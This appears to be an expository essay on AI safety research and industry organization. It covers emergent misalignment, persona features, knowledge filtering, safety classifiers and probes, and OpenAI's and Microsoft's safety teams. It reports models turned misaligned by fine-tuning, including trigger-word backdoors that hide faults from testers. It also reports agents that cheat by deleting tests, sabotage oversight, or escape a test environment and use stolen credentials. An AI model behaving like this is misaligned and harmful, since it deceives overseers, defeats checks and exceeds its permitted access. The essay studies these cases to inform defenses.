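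The researchers then asked it questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, including harmful or illegal advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never did this. The rate was about 50% with GPT-4.1, a newer model, while weaker models hardly showed the effect. The team released its first results in February 2025 under the name "emergent misalignment", and *Nature* published the fuller paper in January 2026.

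The researchers selected the questions and used GPT-4o to score the answers for harm, so the 20% is not a rate for ordinary conversations. They also warned that their tests may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice. The comparison with the original model is still striking because both versions answered the same questions.

The most informative control used the same insecure code, but the user asked for a security flaw, for example to teach a class. Models trained on these examples did not become misaligned in the same way, and neither did models trained on secure code. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause the problem. Betley and colleagues suggested that the difference comes from the assistant's apparent intention, because it looks malicious when it adds a flaw without telling the user, but not when the user wants one for teaching.

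The problem is hard to test for because it depends on the form of the question. When the researchers asked for answers formatted as a Python program, every model trained on insecure code, including some that had seemed fine, gave more misaligned answers. They also produced models that misbehaved only when a message contained a particular word, so a customer who tested without that word would find nothing wrong.

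Stopping the training early isn't an easy fix either. Betley and colleagues checked an open model from Alibaba every ten steps as it trained. Models trained on insecure code began to differ in misalignment from those trained on secure code after about 40 steps, but the models were still getting better at the coding task. A developer who stopped at that point would have lost some of the skill the training was for. The effect also appeared in a version of the model that had only been pretrained, so it can't be just a side effect of how companies train models to be safe.

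### A character that comes with the code

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers used a tool called a sparse autoencoder to break these down into 2.1 million features, each of which tends to be active on a particular kind of text. They selected the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on bad answers, then strengthened or weakened each one to see whether the model's behavior changed.

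The feature with the strongest effect was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several other important features involved sarcasm and joke advice.

Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning it on text with hidden flaws makes it more likely to imitate a malicious character, because such a character would write that text, and the model then takes on the character's other habits too. They fine-tuned one model only on bad advice about car maintenance. When a user asked it for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

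A calculation shows why the teacher's request could make so much difference. Suppose the author of a program is either an honest programmer, who hides a flaw in 1% of programs, or a saboteur, who does so in 90%. Each flawed program multiplies the odds in favor of the saboteur by 90. Even if those odds start at one to a million, four flawed programs bring them to

90⁴ / 1,000,000 ≈ 66 to 1.

The honest programmer would also supply the flaw if the user had asked for it, so the odds hardly change. Training also favors whatever makes the examples more likely, though it doesn't literally perform this calculation.

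The explanation has held up fairly well. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) tested it on four models with public parameters. Strengthening single features in well-behaved models produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and adjusting features in misaligned models brought those models back almost to normal. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

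The effect has limits. Most of the experiments used bad answers that another model had written on request. When Wang and colleagues used incorrect answers written by people, the model became broadly misaligned only if it also became slightly incoherent or had been slightly misaligned to begin with. Models that learned to cheat on real coding problems did not become broadly misaligned, although they became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight. A few mistakes in a training set may also do no visible harm. Mild misalignment appeared when 75% of the code examples were insecure, or when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong.

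The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, before behavioral tests showed any problem. Engineers might be able to use it as an early warning, but only for faults they already know to look for.

The misalignment was also easy to correct. Fine-tuning the misaligned GPT-4o on 120 examples of secure code reduced its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%, and the same number of examples of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. But the model trained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code, which suggests that the broad misalignment and the tendency to write insecure code were partly separable.

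### Knowledge, refusal and judgment

Language models have knowledge, can refuse requests, and show better or worse judgment in situations that nobody has listed. The evidence that these abilities can be separated varies a great deal from one ability to another. A good pharmacist similarly knows which drugs are dangerous together, refuses to sell some drugs without a prescription, and notices when a customer has misunderstood a label. The pharmacy's owner can write the prescription rule in a handbook, but it is much harder to write down everything the pharmacist should notice.

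Betley and colleagues found that refusal and judgment can change independently. Models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests did so without becoming broadly misaligned. Models fine-tuned on insecure code gave malicious advice to people who had asked for nothing harmful, but a company that tested only for refusals might have approved these models because they typically still refused openly harmful requests.

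Their main result suggests that a model's judgment is hard to divide by subject. In Parnas's design, a programmer can change how lines are stored without affecting the alphabetizer. But a customer who fine-tunes a model to write code may also change how it talks to someone who is bored or short of money, because the same features seem to affect both.

The persona features work more like controls for types of character than like a separate ethics component, even though researchers can turn them up and down. Turning down the toxic persona makes a model less malicious, but it doesn't supply judgments about whether a loan is fair or a joke is cruel. Different features also have different effects. In Wang and colleagues' tests, strengthening the toxic persona led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while strengthening one of the sarcasm features did produce factual errors.

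### Removing what a model knows

Knowledge has proved much easier to separate. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models after removing documents related to biological weapons from the pretraining data. Their stronger filter discarded any document with at least two terms from a list. It removed about 8% of the documents from the main part of pretraining and 9% from a shorter final stage. A weaker version used a classifier to keep harmless documents in the final stage, so it removed only about 5% there. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model.

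The filtered models did much worse on questions about the removed subject, and the researchers observed no loss in unrelated abilities. Always choosing the longest of the four answers on the standard test scored 46%, when random guessing should score 25%, so the researchers left out questions that other models could answer from the choices alone.

Filtering out the material before training also had a more lasting effect than suppressing it afterward. When the researchers trained the models further on harmless encyclopedia articles, the filtered models still lacked the knowledge, but the suppression quickly wore off in models that had learned the material and then been trained to suppress it.

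A filtered model did well on questions it could not otherwise answer when it was given a passage that contained the answer. O'Brien and colleagues pointed out that a company that runs its own model could therefore connect the model to a restricted database for trusted users only. Dangerous knowledge would then be something like a module, with its own access rules, while the ability to read and apply it stayed in the model.

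Filtering depends on labeling documents correctly, which is difficult when there are hundreds of millions of them. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tried keeping all the documents and confining a subject to chosen parameters instead. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on the English Wikipedia and reserved some of those parameters for biology:

1. When the model trained on an article labeled as biology, only the reserved parameters could change.
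2. When it trained on an article labeled as something else, the reserved parameters were switched off, so the model learned to manage without them.
3. When the label was uncertain, the model trained normally.
4. After training, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero.

In a smaller experiment with English and Spanish stories, unlabeled Spanish text mostly changed the parameters reserved for Spanish, even though its updates weren't restricted to them. Labeling mistakes therefore do less harm with this method than with a filter, where every missed document trains the whole model.

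The method removed more knowledge of biology than filtering did for a given level of performance on other subjects, whether the filter removed only biology or also medicine, chemistry and environmental science. But the model learned general knowledge 6% more slowly. Leakage of Spanish into the other parameters fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging, but all these models are tiny by commercial standards.

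*Memorization Sinks* (2025) reports a less favorable result from using a similar method to force repeated passages, which models tend to memorize word for word, into chosen parts of a model. General performance suffered even before those parts were removed, and removing them did further damage as training went on. The two results don't flatly contradict each other, because a memorized passage differs from a subject and Shilov and colleagues had changed the method to make it less disruptive. But they suggest that success depends on such details, and that knowledge confined to one place isn't necessarily safe to remove.

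Filters also have trouble with anything other than knowledge. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on the insecure code, then had it write sequences of numbers. They removed every sequence containing a number with unpleasant associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. That model could also become misaligned. A reviewer would have had no reason to reject the remaining sequences, because whatever carried the misalignment was not a fact.

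### A judge that reads the model's activations

Safeguard classifiers separate refusal from the rest of the model. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two classifiers attached to Claude, the company's language model, one that screens what the user writes and one that screens what Claude writes. Anthropic started from a written list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content, which permits recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. It used Claude to turn the list into many example conversations and trained the classifiers on them.

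gpt-oss-safeguard reads its policy each time it judges a text, but changing Anthropic's list has no effect until someone generates new examples and retrains the classifiers. Updating the list and retraining can still be a practical way to correct mistakes, according to the paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). In preliminary tests, the researchers reduced wrongful refusals by adding to the list harmless topics that an earlier version had refused too often, then retraining.

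The 2025 classifiers increased the computing required by 23.7%. With them, Claude also refused about 19 more conversations in a sample of 5,000 ordinary ones, an increase of 0.38 percentage points that could have been due to chance. A year later, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reported that a new version added roughly 1% to computing and had a refusal rate of 0.05%.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a redesign whose first change was to replace two classifiers, which judged the question and the answer separately, with one that evaluates the whole exchange. An answer such as "Heat it gently and stir until it thickens" could be about custard or something dangerous, and only the question shows which. Judging the two sides separately has the same weakness as approving the two salary reports from Ann's firm one at a time.

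Next they split the work into two stages. A classifier that used little compute examined all the traffic and passed about 10% of it to a more accurate one. The first classifier could be overcautious because it referred doubtful exchanges instead of refusing them.

Finally, they replaced the lightweight classifier with a probe, which reads the activations that Claude already computes while writing its answer. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful. In one example from Cunningham and colleagues, for a Google model, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of a word), while even a small separate model needs about 8 billion. In the final system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the separate classifier, and the decision on those exchanges combines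 both scores.

| Design | Computing cost of the safeguards (2025 design = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate judges for input and output | 100 | 0.073% |
| One judge for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a separate classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic describes an 87% fall in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% comes from an earlier test. In the table where Cunningham and colleagues compare the designs directly, refusals fell by only about a third, and the two intermediate designs had lower refusal rates than the final one. The figures also count every refusal, including any that were justified.

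The judge seems to have improved partly by becoming less separate. Letting one classifier see both sides of the conversation nearly halved refusals, though it increased compute by half. Reading Claude's activations then reduced the system's compute to about an eighth of what the two-stage version used. But some of the savings had nothing to do with separation, because switching to a newer, more efficient classifier had already cut the compute needed to judge whole exchanges by two-thirds.

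An earlier Anthropic study also found that a classifier that reused the main model's internal computations slightly outperformed a standalone one that added about 25% to the computing, although Anthropic cautioned that the result needed tougher tests before it could be taken at face value. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for Google's models, in which a probe handles the clear cases and a classifier that needs more computing handles the uncertain ones.

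A probe partly answers the full-understanding argument, which is that a small judge can't foresee harms that only a better-informed actor could predict. The probe is tiny, but it uses the main model's understanding of the conversation instead of building its own. But if nothing in Claude's activations distinguishes a harmful plan from a harmless one, no choice of probe weights will detect the difference.

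A probe that depends on Claude can complement a separate classifier better than a second classifier would. Cunningham and colleagues compared the scores of different judges and found that the probe's scores matched a separate classifier's less closely than two separate classifiers' scores matched each other. Combining the probe with a classifier therefore caught mistakes that a second classifier would probably have repeated. This was so even though a judge that depends on the main model might be expected to share its blind spots, as Ariane's backup computer shared the fault of the first.

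Developers who use probes give up some flexibility. A probe's weights fit one model's activations, so a new version of Claude needs a new probe, whereas a classifier that reads only text can keep working. An outside company can attach gpt-oss-safeguard to almost any model, but it needs access to a model's activations to attach a probe.

All these results concern refusal in a narrow area, since Cunningham and colleagues tested only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Specialists in that area can describe most of the information they want to withhold, and a chemistry student rarely needs it. The tests provide little evidence about whether a classifier could recognize the sort of answer that Betley's misaligned models gave. Such an answer might encourage a bored teenager to do something reckless without mentioning a weapon.

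### Adding good examples from the start

If a model learns its characters from pretraining text, developers could try to improve the characters in that text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested this by adding artificial documents about well-behaved AI systems to a model's training data. Some versions of the model received these documents throughout pretraining, some in a later stage called midtraining, and some in a further round of training after that. All versions then went through the usual fine-tuning. The researchers measured how often each version chose a misaligned answer to multiple-choice questions.

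| How the instructions described the model | Documents added throughout | Added in midtraining | Added afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No description | 12.8% | 16.1% | 9.1% |
| An AI assistant | 8.8% | 14.1% | 12.3% |
| A helpful AI assistant | 9.1% | 14.7% | 13.3% |
| A helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant | 5.9% | 9.8% | 10.6% |

Adding the documents throughout gave the lowest rate in three of the four cases, and the effect persisted after fine-tuning. This is some evidence for starting early, as Lipner and Howard recommended for security. But the best time to add the documents depended on a few words of instruction, and multiple-choice questions are a weak test of how a model would treat someone who needs help.

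Adding documents doesn't reliably shape what a model learns, either. O'Brien and colleagues mixed false information about biological threats into the last stage of pretraining, hoping to reduce their models' knowledge of the subject even further. This had no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the models' scores on the subject. The researchers suspected that the false documents had made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

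Mistakes made this early are also harder to undo. If Anthropic finds that its classifier refuses questions about fertilizer, it can add fertilizer to the list of harmless topics and retrain the classifier without changing Claude. If documents spread through the pretraining data teach a model something unwanted, the developer has to repeat pretraining or correct the model by fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues corrected a fault with 120 examples, which suggests that a correction can take few examples, but they had created the fault deliberately and knew how to measure it.

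## OpenAI's safety teams and Conway's law

An AI company has to decide who works on safety and whom they report to, whether that work means training good conduct into a model or attaching a classifier to it. OpenAI has changed this arrangement several times since 2023, giving some safety researchers their own teams, then breaking up those teams and moving the staff into other groups. The programmer Melvin Conway argued in 1968 that such decisions also affect the product, because people tend to produce designs that copy the structure of their organization. Software engineers call this Conway's law.

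### Why a design might copy its organization

A chatbot might consist of a language model, a classifier that screens the model's answers, and an app that displays them. The app can show each answer word by word as the model writes it, or wait until the classifier has approved the whole answer. Showing it word by word feels faster, but then the classifier has to screen unfinished answers, and the app must be able to remove text the user has begun to read. If the people building the app never talk to the people building the classifier, the app may well show the first half of a harmful answer before the classifier blocks the rest.

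Conway (1968), in *How Do Committees Invent?*, made a general argument about such cases:

1. Draw the system as dots joined by lines. Each dot is a part, and a line joins two parts that have to work together.
2. For each part, find the group that designed it.
3. If a line joins two parts, their designers must have agreed on an interface, so the two groups communicated.
4. If no line joins two parts, their designers had nothing to negotiate.
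5. A drawing of which groups communicated will therefore match the drawing of the system, except that parts designed by the same group shrink to a single dot.

Conway conceded in a footnote that this might be trivial, depending on what counts as meaningful negotiation. A heater works with an extension lead even if the two manufacturers have never heard of each other, because both followed a published standard for plugs. The third step holds in this case only if reading the standard counts as communication. The fourth step has a more serious gap, because parts can affect each other without any agreed interface, as the heater affects the curtain. Such interactions are often the dangerous ones, and neither drawing shows them.

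The argument also doesn't establish whether the system's design or the company's structure comes first. A company could choose a design and then arrange its staff to suit. But Conway thought that managers usually have to assign people before they understand the system well, and that each assignment rules out designs that depend on communication between groups that can't communicate. For example, a classifier team that has no contact with the people training the main model can still build a classifier that reads text, but not a probe like Anthropic's, because the probe's weights have to fit the main model's activations.

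Conway's own evidence was anecdotal. A research organization assigned five people to write a COBOL compiler and three to write an ALGOL compiler. The COBOL compiler ran in five phases and the ALGOL compiler in three. Conway later recalled that the *Harvard Business Review* had rejected the paper because he hadn't proved his thesis. *Datamation*, a computer magazine, published it instead, and Fred Brooks named the law in *The Mythical Man-Month*, his book on managing software projects.

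A large company can't avoid the problem by having everyone talk to everyone. A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 8 people form 28 pairs and 800 form 319,600. Managers therefore have to restrict who talks to whom. Conway advised organizing a project around the need to communicate, and keeping the organization flexible because the first design is almost never the best.

### Evidence from ordinary software

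In 2008 Nagappan, Murphy and Basili, in *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*, tested a related claim, that a company's structure affects how often its software fails. They studied 3,404 program files from Microsoft's Windows Vista, containing more than 50 million lines of code in total. For each file, they calculated eight measures of the organization behind it, including how many engineers had edited the file, how many of them had since left, and the level of the lowest manager whose staff had made more than 75% of the edits. In their example, a manager whose staff made 190 of a file's 250 edits, or 76%, counts as the file's owner.

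The researchers used these measures to predict which files would be prone to failure in the six months after Vista's release. They fitted a model to a random two-thirds of the files, tested it on the rest, and repeated this 50 times with different random splits. On average, 87% of the files the model flagged were failure-prone, and it flagged 84% of all failure-prone files. They also compared it with five models based on more traditional measures.

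| What the model used | Number of measures | Share of flagged files that were failure-prone | Share of failure-prone files that it flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organization | 8 | 86.2% | 84.0% |
| Amount of change to the code | 3 | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| Complexity of the code | 19 | 79.3% | 66.0% |
| Dependencies between files | 5 | 74.4% | 69.9% |
| How much of the code the tests covered | 2 | 83.8% | 54.4% |
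| Bugs found before release | 1 | 73.8% | 62.9% |

The organizational model did best on both counts, though having more measures gave it an advantage over the models with only one or two. It also included the number of times engineers had edited each file, which reflects the code as much as the company.

A bigger difficulty is that a hard file attracts more engineers and more edits, and would probably fail more often in any organization. The measures could therefore predict failures very well even if putting each file under a single manager would prevent none of them. Nagappan and colleagues claimed only that the measures were good predictors. Their study also covered a single product, and two of the three researchers worked for Microsoft, though not on Windows.

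*Exploring the duality between product and organizational architectures* (MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak, 2012) came closer to testing Conway's law than the Vista study, which didn't examine whether the design of Windows copied Microsoft's organization. It compared pairs of programs that did the same job. In each pair, one program was developed by a company's dedicated team, working in one place under formal managers, and the other by scattered volunteers as open-source software, which anyone may read and change. If Conway was right, the volunteers' programs should have been more modular, because people who rarely meet would find it hard to coordinate closely connected parts.

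The researchers extracted the dependencies between components from the code and measured how far a change to one component could spread to others. In every pair, the open-source program was significantly more modular, by as much as a factor of eight. In a program of 100 files, an eightfold difference would mean that a typical change could affect 5 files instead of 40.

Comparing programs with the same function rules out the explanation that some jobs need more tightly connected code. But modularity may be a cause of open-source projects' success rather than a result of how their developers are organized. Linus Torvalds, who started the open-source system Linux, has suggested that open-source development requires modularity to succeed. If so, volunteers may abandon tangled projects early, leaving mostly modular ones to study.

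Colfer and Baldwin's *The mirroring hypothesis* provides the broadest evidence. It reviews 142 empirical studies of whether ties between people correspond to technical dependencies in their work, and finds that the pattern is prevalent within and between firms but not universal. An earlier version, *The Mirroring Hypothesis*, covered 102 studies, roughly two-thirds of which supported the hypothesis. Support was weakest for open collaborative projects, where people in different organizations often work on closely connected code. They can do this because everyone can see the current state of the whole program and act on what they see. This is consistent with the comparison of matched programs, because open-source code can be more modular than commercial code and still contain many dependencies between strangers' work.

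Colfer and Baldwin also found that when technology changes quickly, firms probably do better if their staff also understand parts they don't make. Sorkun and Furlan (2017) concluded that whether an organization's structure matches its product's depends on six factors, including how fast component technology changes. AI companies' technology changes very quickly, so they have reason to be wary of limiting what people know to what they work on.

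None of these studies measured the behavior of an AI model, and Conway's law fits a language model poorly because teams that never speak can still adjust the same parameters. If one team fine-tunes a model to write code and another fine-tunes it to give health advice, their work can interact, as in Betley and colleagues' experiments, and neither team may notice before a user does. Conway's law is more likely to hold for the rest of the system, such as the classifiers, the test environments and the procedure for approving a release.

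### OpenAI's reorganizations

In 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the company's computing power. The company dissolved the team in May 2024, when its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), OpenAI said it would integrate the work more deeply with its research teams and had begun doing so weeks earlier.

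Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* quotes his complaint that the team had been "struggling for compute" despite the promise. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that the company was willing to delay releases for safety.

OpenAI's next team with "alignment" in its name was Mission Alignment, created in September 2024 under Joshua Achiam. By February 2026 OpenAI had disbanded the team, moved its seven employees elsewhere and made Achiam "chief futurist". The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026) calls the team Superalignment's successor, but it may have had a different job. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, which broke the news, describes the team's purpose as promoting the company's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits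 everyone.

Platformer's description seems more reliable because it gives a specific purpose, whereas The Next Web mentions the connection only in passing. If Platformer is right, the team's end is weak evidence of how OpenAI organizes research on making models safe.

In a larger change in July 2026, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, in a new role as vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had led safety systems for two years, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became his interim replacement. Chen explained in a memo, quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), that OpenAI had "bigger coordination challenges around safety" than ever before because it was training models at a much faster pace and releasing them sooner. This reasoning is close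 to Conway's advice to organize around the need to communicate.

The same month, a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the agents used stolen credentials to get information they needed for a task.

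*Wired* reported the reorganization on July 10, and OpenAI dated the attack to July 11–13. New reporting lines would have had very little time to affect the agents or the test, so the timing doesn't show that the reorganization caused the breach. It doesn't show that the previous structure was to blame either, since a company with any structure can fail to isolate a test properly.

A few weeks later, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI had set up the team in 2023 to assess whether its models could contribute to catastrophes, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. The company had already reorganized the team more than once. It removed the team's first head in July 2024, according to CNBC's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*. After his successor stepped down in 2025, a spokesperson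 told Obsolete that several teams now shared the work and that a committee, the Safety Advisory Group, had taken over its governance (*Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*).

OpenAI disputes the *Financial Times*'s 2026 report. A spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*). The spokesperson said that the leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The newspaper has not withdrawn its report.

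Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams are responsible for separate subjects, and disagree mainly about whether those people still make up a team. Constantin argued in the article that no single team now saw the whole picture, while OpenAI's reply implies that Jain sees it. The practical question is whether the people covering different subjects compare results.

Suppose a model knows too little biology to worry the biology reviewers. The cybersecurity reviewers find it good at breaking into poorly protected computers, but judge this acceptable because it can't get into banks or power stations. Neither group has considered that a university laboratory might keep dangerous instructions on a poorly protected computer, where the model could find the biology it lacks. One person who read both sets of results closely could notice this, whatever OpenAI called the team, but she probably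 wouldn't if the reviewers gave her only a rating of "acceptable" for each subject.

### Three dismissals

In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI had let two outside organizations, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records about the breach, and Korbak was its main technical contact with METR.

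The researchers say OpenAI used pretexts. In a post reprinted by The Indian Express (2026), Korbak wrote that a manager told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR. He said nobody gave him details or put anything in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents were thinking. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organizations, and he denied sharing any of its intellectual property.

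OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It described a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what they had disclosed, and denied firing them for raising safety concerns. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that they were accused of giving confidential information to an outside safety organization. OpenAI told the newspaper that the misconduct went further.

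Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI hasn't said publicly what information the researchers mishandled. Both accounts could also be partly true. An employee may break a rule about sharing documents, and her employer may treat her more severely because she has been a nuisance.

The three also published a letter urging OpenAI to keep working with outside evaluators and to preserve people's ability to monitor its models. They wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI replied that it agreed about monitoring and was completing contracts with outside assessors. That leaves the question of what employees may tell those assessors. A company has legitimate secrets, but an evaluator who receives only approved documents may never learn which others to request. Clear written rules would let staff speak freely within them and let the company cite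 a specific rule when it accused someone of a breach.

### Early influence and the power to refuse

Chen argued that putting safety and research under one executive would give safety staff an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and products. Lipner and Howard gave a similar reason for assigning a security adviser to each Microsoft product from the start.

The case is stronger when releases are frequent. If a safety team needs six weeks to review each model and the company releases one every four weeks, the team can review only eight or nine of the year's thirteen releases. The company can hire more reviewers, make the reviews shorter, or have the reviewers work alongside the developers during training, when they can still change it.

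An employee who helps build a model may find it harder to stop its release. A tester might discover, two days before a launch, that an agent used a password it had found in someone else's file. If she reports to the executive responsible for the launch, he has to weigh her discovery against his own deadline. Even if he is honest, he may persuade himself that the problem can wait for the next version. The Next Web reports that critics worry safety staff inside a research organization have less leverage to delay or block a product.

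NASA faced a similar conflict with the space shuttle *Columbia*, which broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. During the launch, a piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank had damaged the left wing. Earlier flights had also lost foam without disaster, and managers had come to accept it. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers wanted pictures of the wing, but managers did not obtain them.

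The board that investigated the accident found that the managers responsible for the shuttle's schedule and cost also controlled exceptions to its technical requirements. It recommended that NASA set up an independent engineering authority with sole power to grant such exceptions and no responsibility for schedule or cost. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly.

The board wanted the authority's own engineers to maintain the technical standards, analyze hazards across the whole shuttle and decide which events counted as abnormal, rather than rely on other people's summaries. The authority would therefore have had much of the knowledge that integrated staff have, as well as the power to refuse.

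Superalignment was a separate team with well-known leaders, but Leike's complaint suggests that it couldn't make OpenAI deliver the promised computing power. Axios reports that critics see a dedicated team as the best way to make sure safety work gets resources. Superalignment's experience is some evidence against that view, though the work might have received even less without a team to complain. A group with its own name and manager still isn't independent if the people it may need to overrule control its money.

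A company can put safety staff inside its development teams and also have a small separate group decide whether each model is ready. Microsoft's central security team did something similar when it reviewed products that its advisers had helped improve.

OpenAI has some of this structure in its Safety Advisory Group, but under the safety framework the company published in 2025, the group makes recommendations and the company's leaders decide. Outside assessors would be more independent, but their influence will depend on their contracts. If a contract lets them see everything but doesn't let them delay a release or publish their objections, they will have little more power than most critics.

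This arrangement can also lead to too much caution, because a group that can refuse a release but gets no credit for a successful one may block a model that would have done more good than harm. NASA could accept long delays because nobody else was about to launch a rival shuttle. OpenAI's leaders may believe that a delay will only let a less careful competitor go first. If true, that belief would justify less caution, but it is also convenient for a company that wants to release its product, which is a reason to have someone else check it.

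### Connecting teams to model behavior

Like OpenAI, Meta moved safety staff into other groups. In November 2023, it broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to the group developing its generative AI products. Axios reports that Google also reorganized such teams, and that the companies all argued this work should take place throughout the company instead of in a separate team.

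Meta's experience doesn't show whether they were right. Its models behave differently from OpenAI's, but the two companies also use different data and training methods. Meta also released many of its models for anyone to download and modify, so people outside the company could remove the safeguards. Comparing the two companies' models would measure the combined effect of all these differences.

Comparing OpenAI's models before and after a reorganization has the same problem, because the later models are also more capable and have different safeguards. The published accounts of the reorganizations mostly cover reporting lines, job titles and departures. Conway's argument depends on communication, and the accounts don't show whether the people who train the models talked more or less often to the people who test them. Reporting lines don't settle this, because researchers may work closely together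 or never meet, whether or not they share a manager.

The Vista study suggests that it would be better to study many small pieces of work inside one company. An AI company trains agents on many automatically scored practice tasks. A badly designed task can reward cheating, for example by giving full marks to an agent that deletes the tests its program was failing. For each task, the company could record who wrote it, whether a safety researcher helped design it or only reviewed it afterward, and whether agents later learned to cheat on it. With thousands of tasks, researchers could compare similar ones that differed mainly in when the safety researcher became involved.

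They would still have to account for managers probably sending safety researchers to the riskiest tasks, which could make the researchers' help look harmful. The company could avoid this bias by randomly choosing which tasks get a safety researcher from the start and which get only a later review. That would test whether early involvement prevents this one kind of fault, but not the value of being able to refuse a release. A company makes too few release decisions to average over, and a disaster prevented by a refusal wouldn't appear in the data.

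## Microsoft's ethics and society team: ethics as a separate job

OpenAI's reorganizations mostly affected people who train and test models. Microsoft's ethics and society team instead helped the designers of ordinary products think about whom those products might hurt. Microsoft eliminated the team in March 2023, while hurrying to add OpenAI's models to its software. It kept a separate Office of Responsible AI, which wrote the company's rules.

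### Writing principles and applying them

The team peaked in 2020 at about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. A former employee said that people would read the Office's principles and say, "I don't know how this applies." The team showed them how the principles applied and wrote rules where there were none. It also designed a role-playing game, Judgment Call, to help designers imagine possible harms during product development.

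Suppose a principle says that products should work for everyone, and a designer has to decide how long a voice assistant waits before it assumes a speaker has finished. Someone who stammers may need several seconds. The principle covers this decision but doesn't mention pauses, and a designer who speaks fluently might never realize that it applies.

In 2022 the team wrote a memo about Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions. In tests, a prompt containing only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting, produced images almost impossible to tell from the artist's own work. The researchers suggested blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace where people could buy their work. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither and launched the tool in several countries. Microsoft says it modified the tool before launch to address the memo's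 concerns, which could also be true if it made other changes.

That October, Microsoft cut the team to about seven people and moved most of the others elsewhere in the company. In a recording that Platformer obtained, John Montgomery, a vice president, told the team that Microsoft's leaders wanted to get OpenAI's models to customers very quickly. He said that more of the work would happen inside product teams, but that the ethics and society team would survive. Five months later, the remaining members learned on a call with Montgomery that the team would be eliminated.

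Microsoft said that over six years it had increased the number of people in its product teams and the Office of Responsible AI who were accountable for putting its principles into practice. That may well be true, but a headcount doesn't show how much of the work gets done, because an engineer who fills in a form once a month counts the same as a philosopher who works on ethics full-time. However, the employees who told Platformer that the closure left a serious gap had lost their jobs or their colleagues, and they didn't yet have products designed without the team to compare with earlier ones.

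Montgomery's plan resembled Microsoft's use of security advisers, but it would match it only if someone outside the product teams, such as the Office of Responsible AI, also checked the finished products.

### Owning ethics

Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), in *Owning Ethics*, call people who do this kind of work "ethics owners". In corporate usage, a project's owner is responsible for it, often across several departments, but oversees the work rather than doing all of it. Metcalf and his colleagues interviewed 17 people at companies with more than 1,000 employees. Most had some responsibility for ethics in their job, and a few had taken it up as a personal mission. One had turned the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into practical guidelines for rejecting customers.

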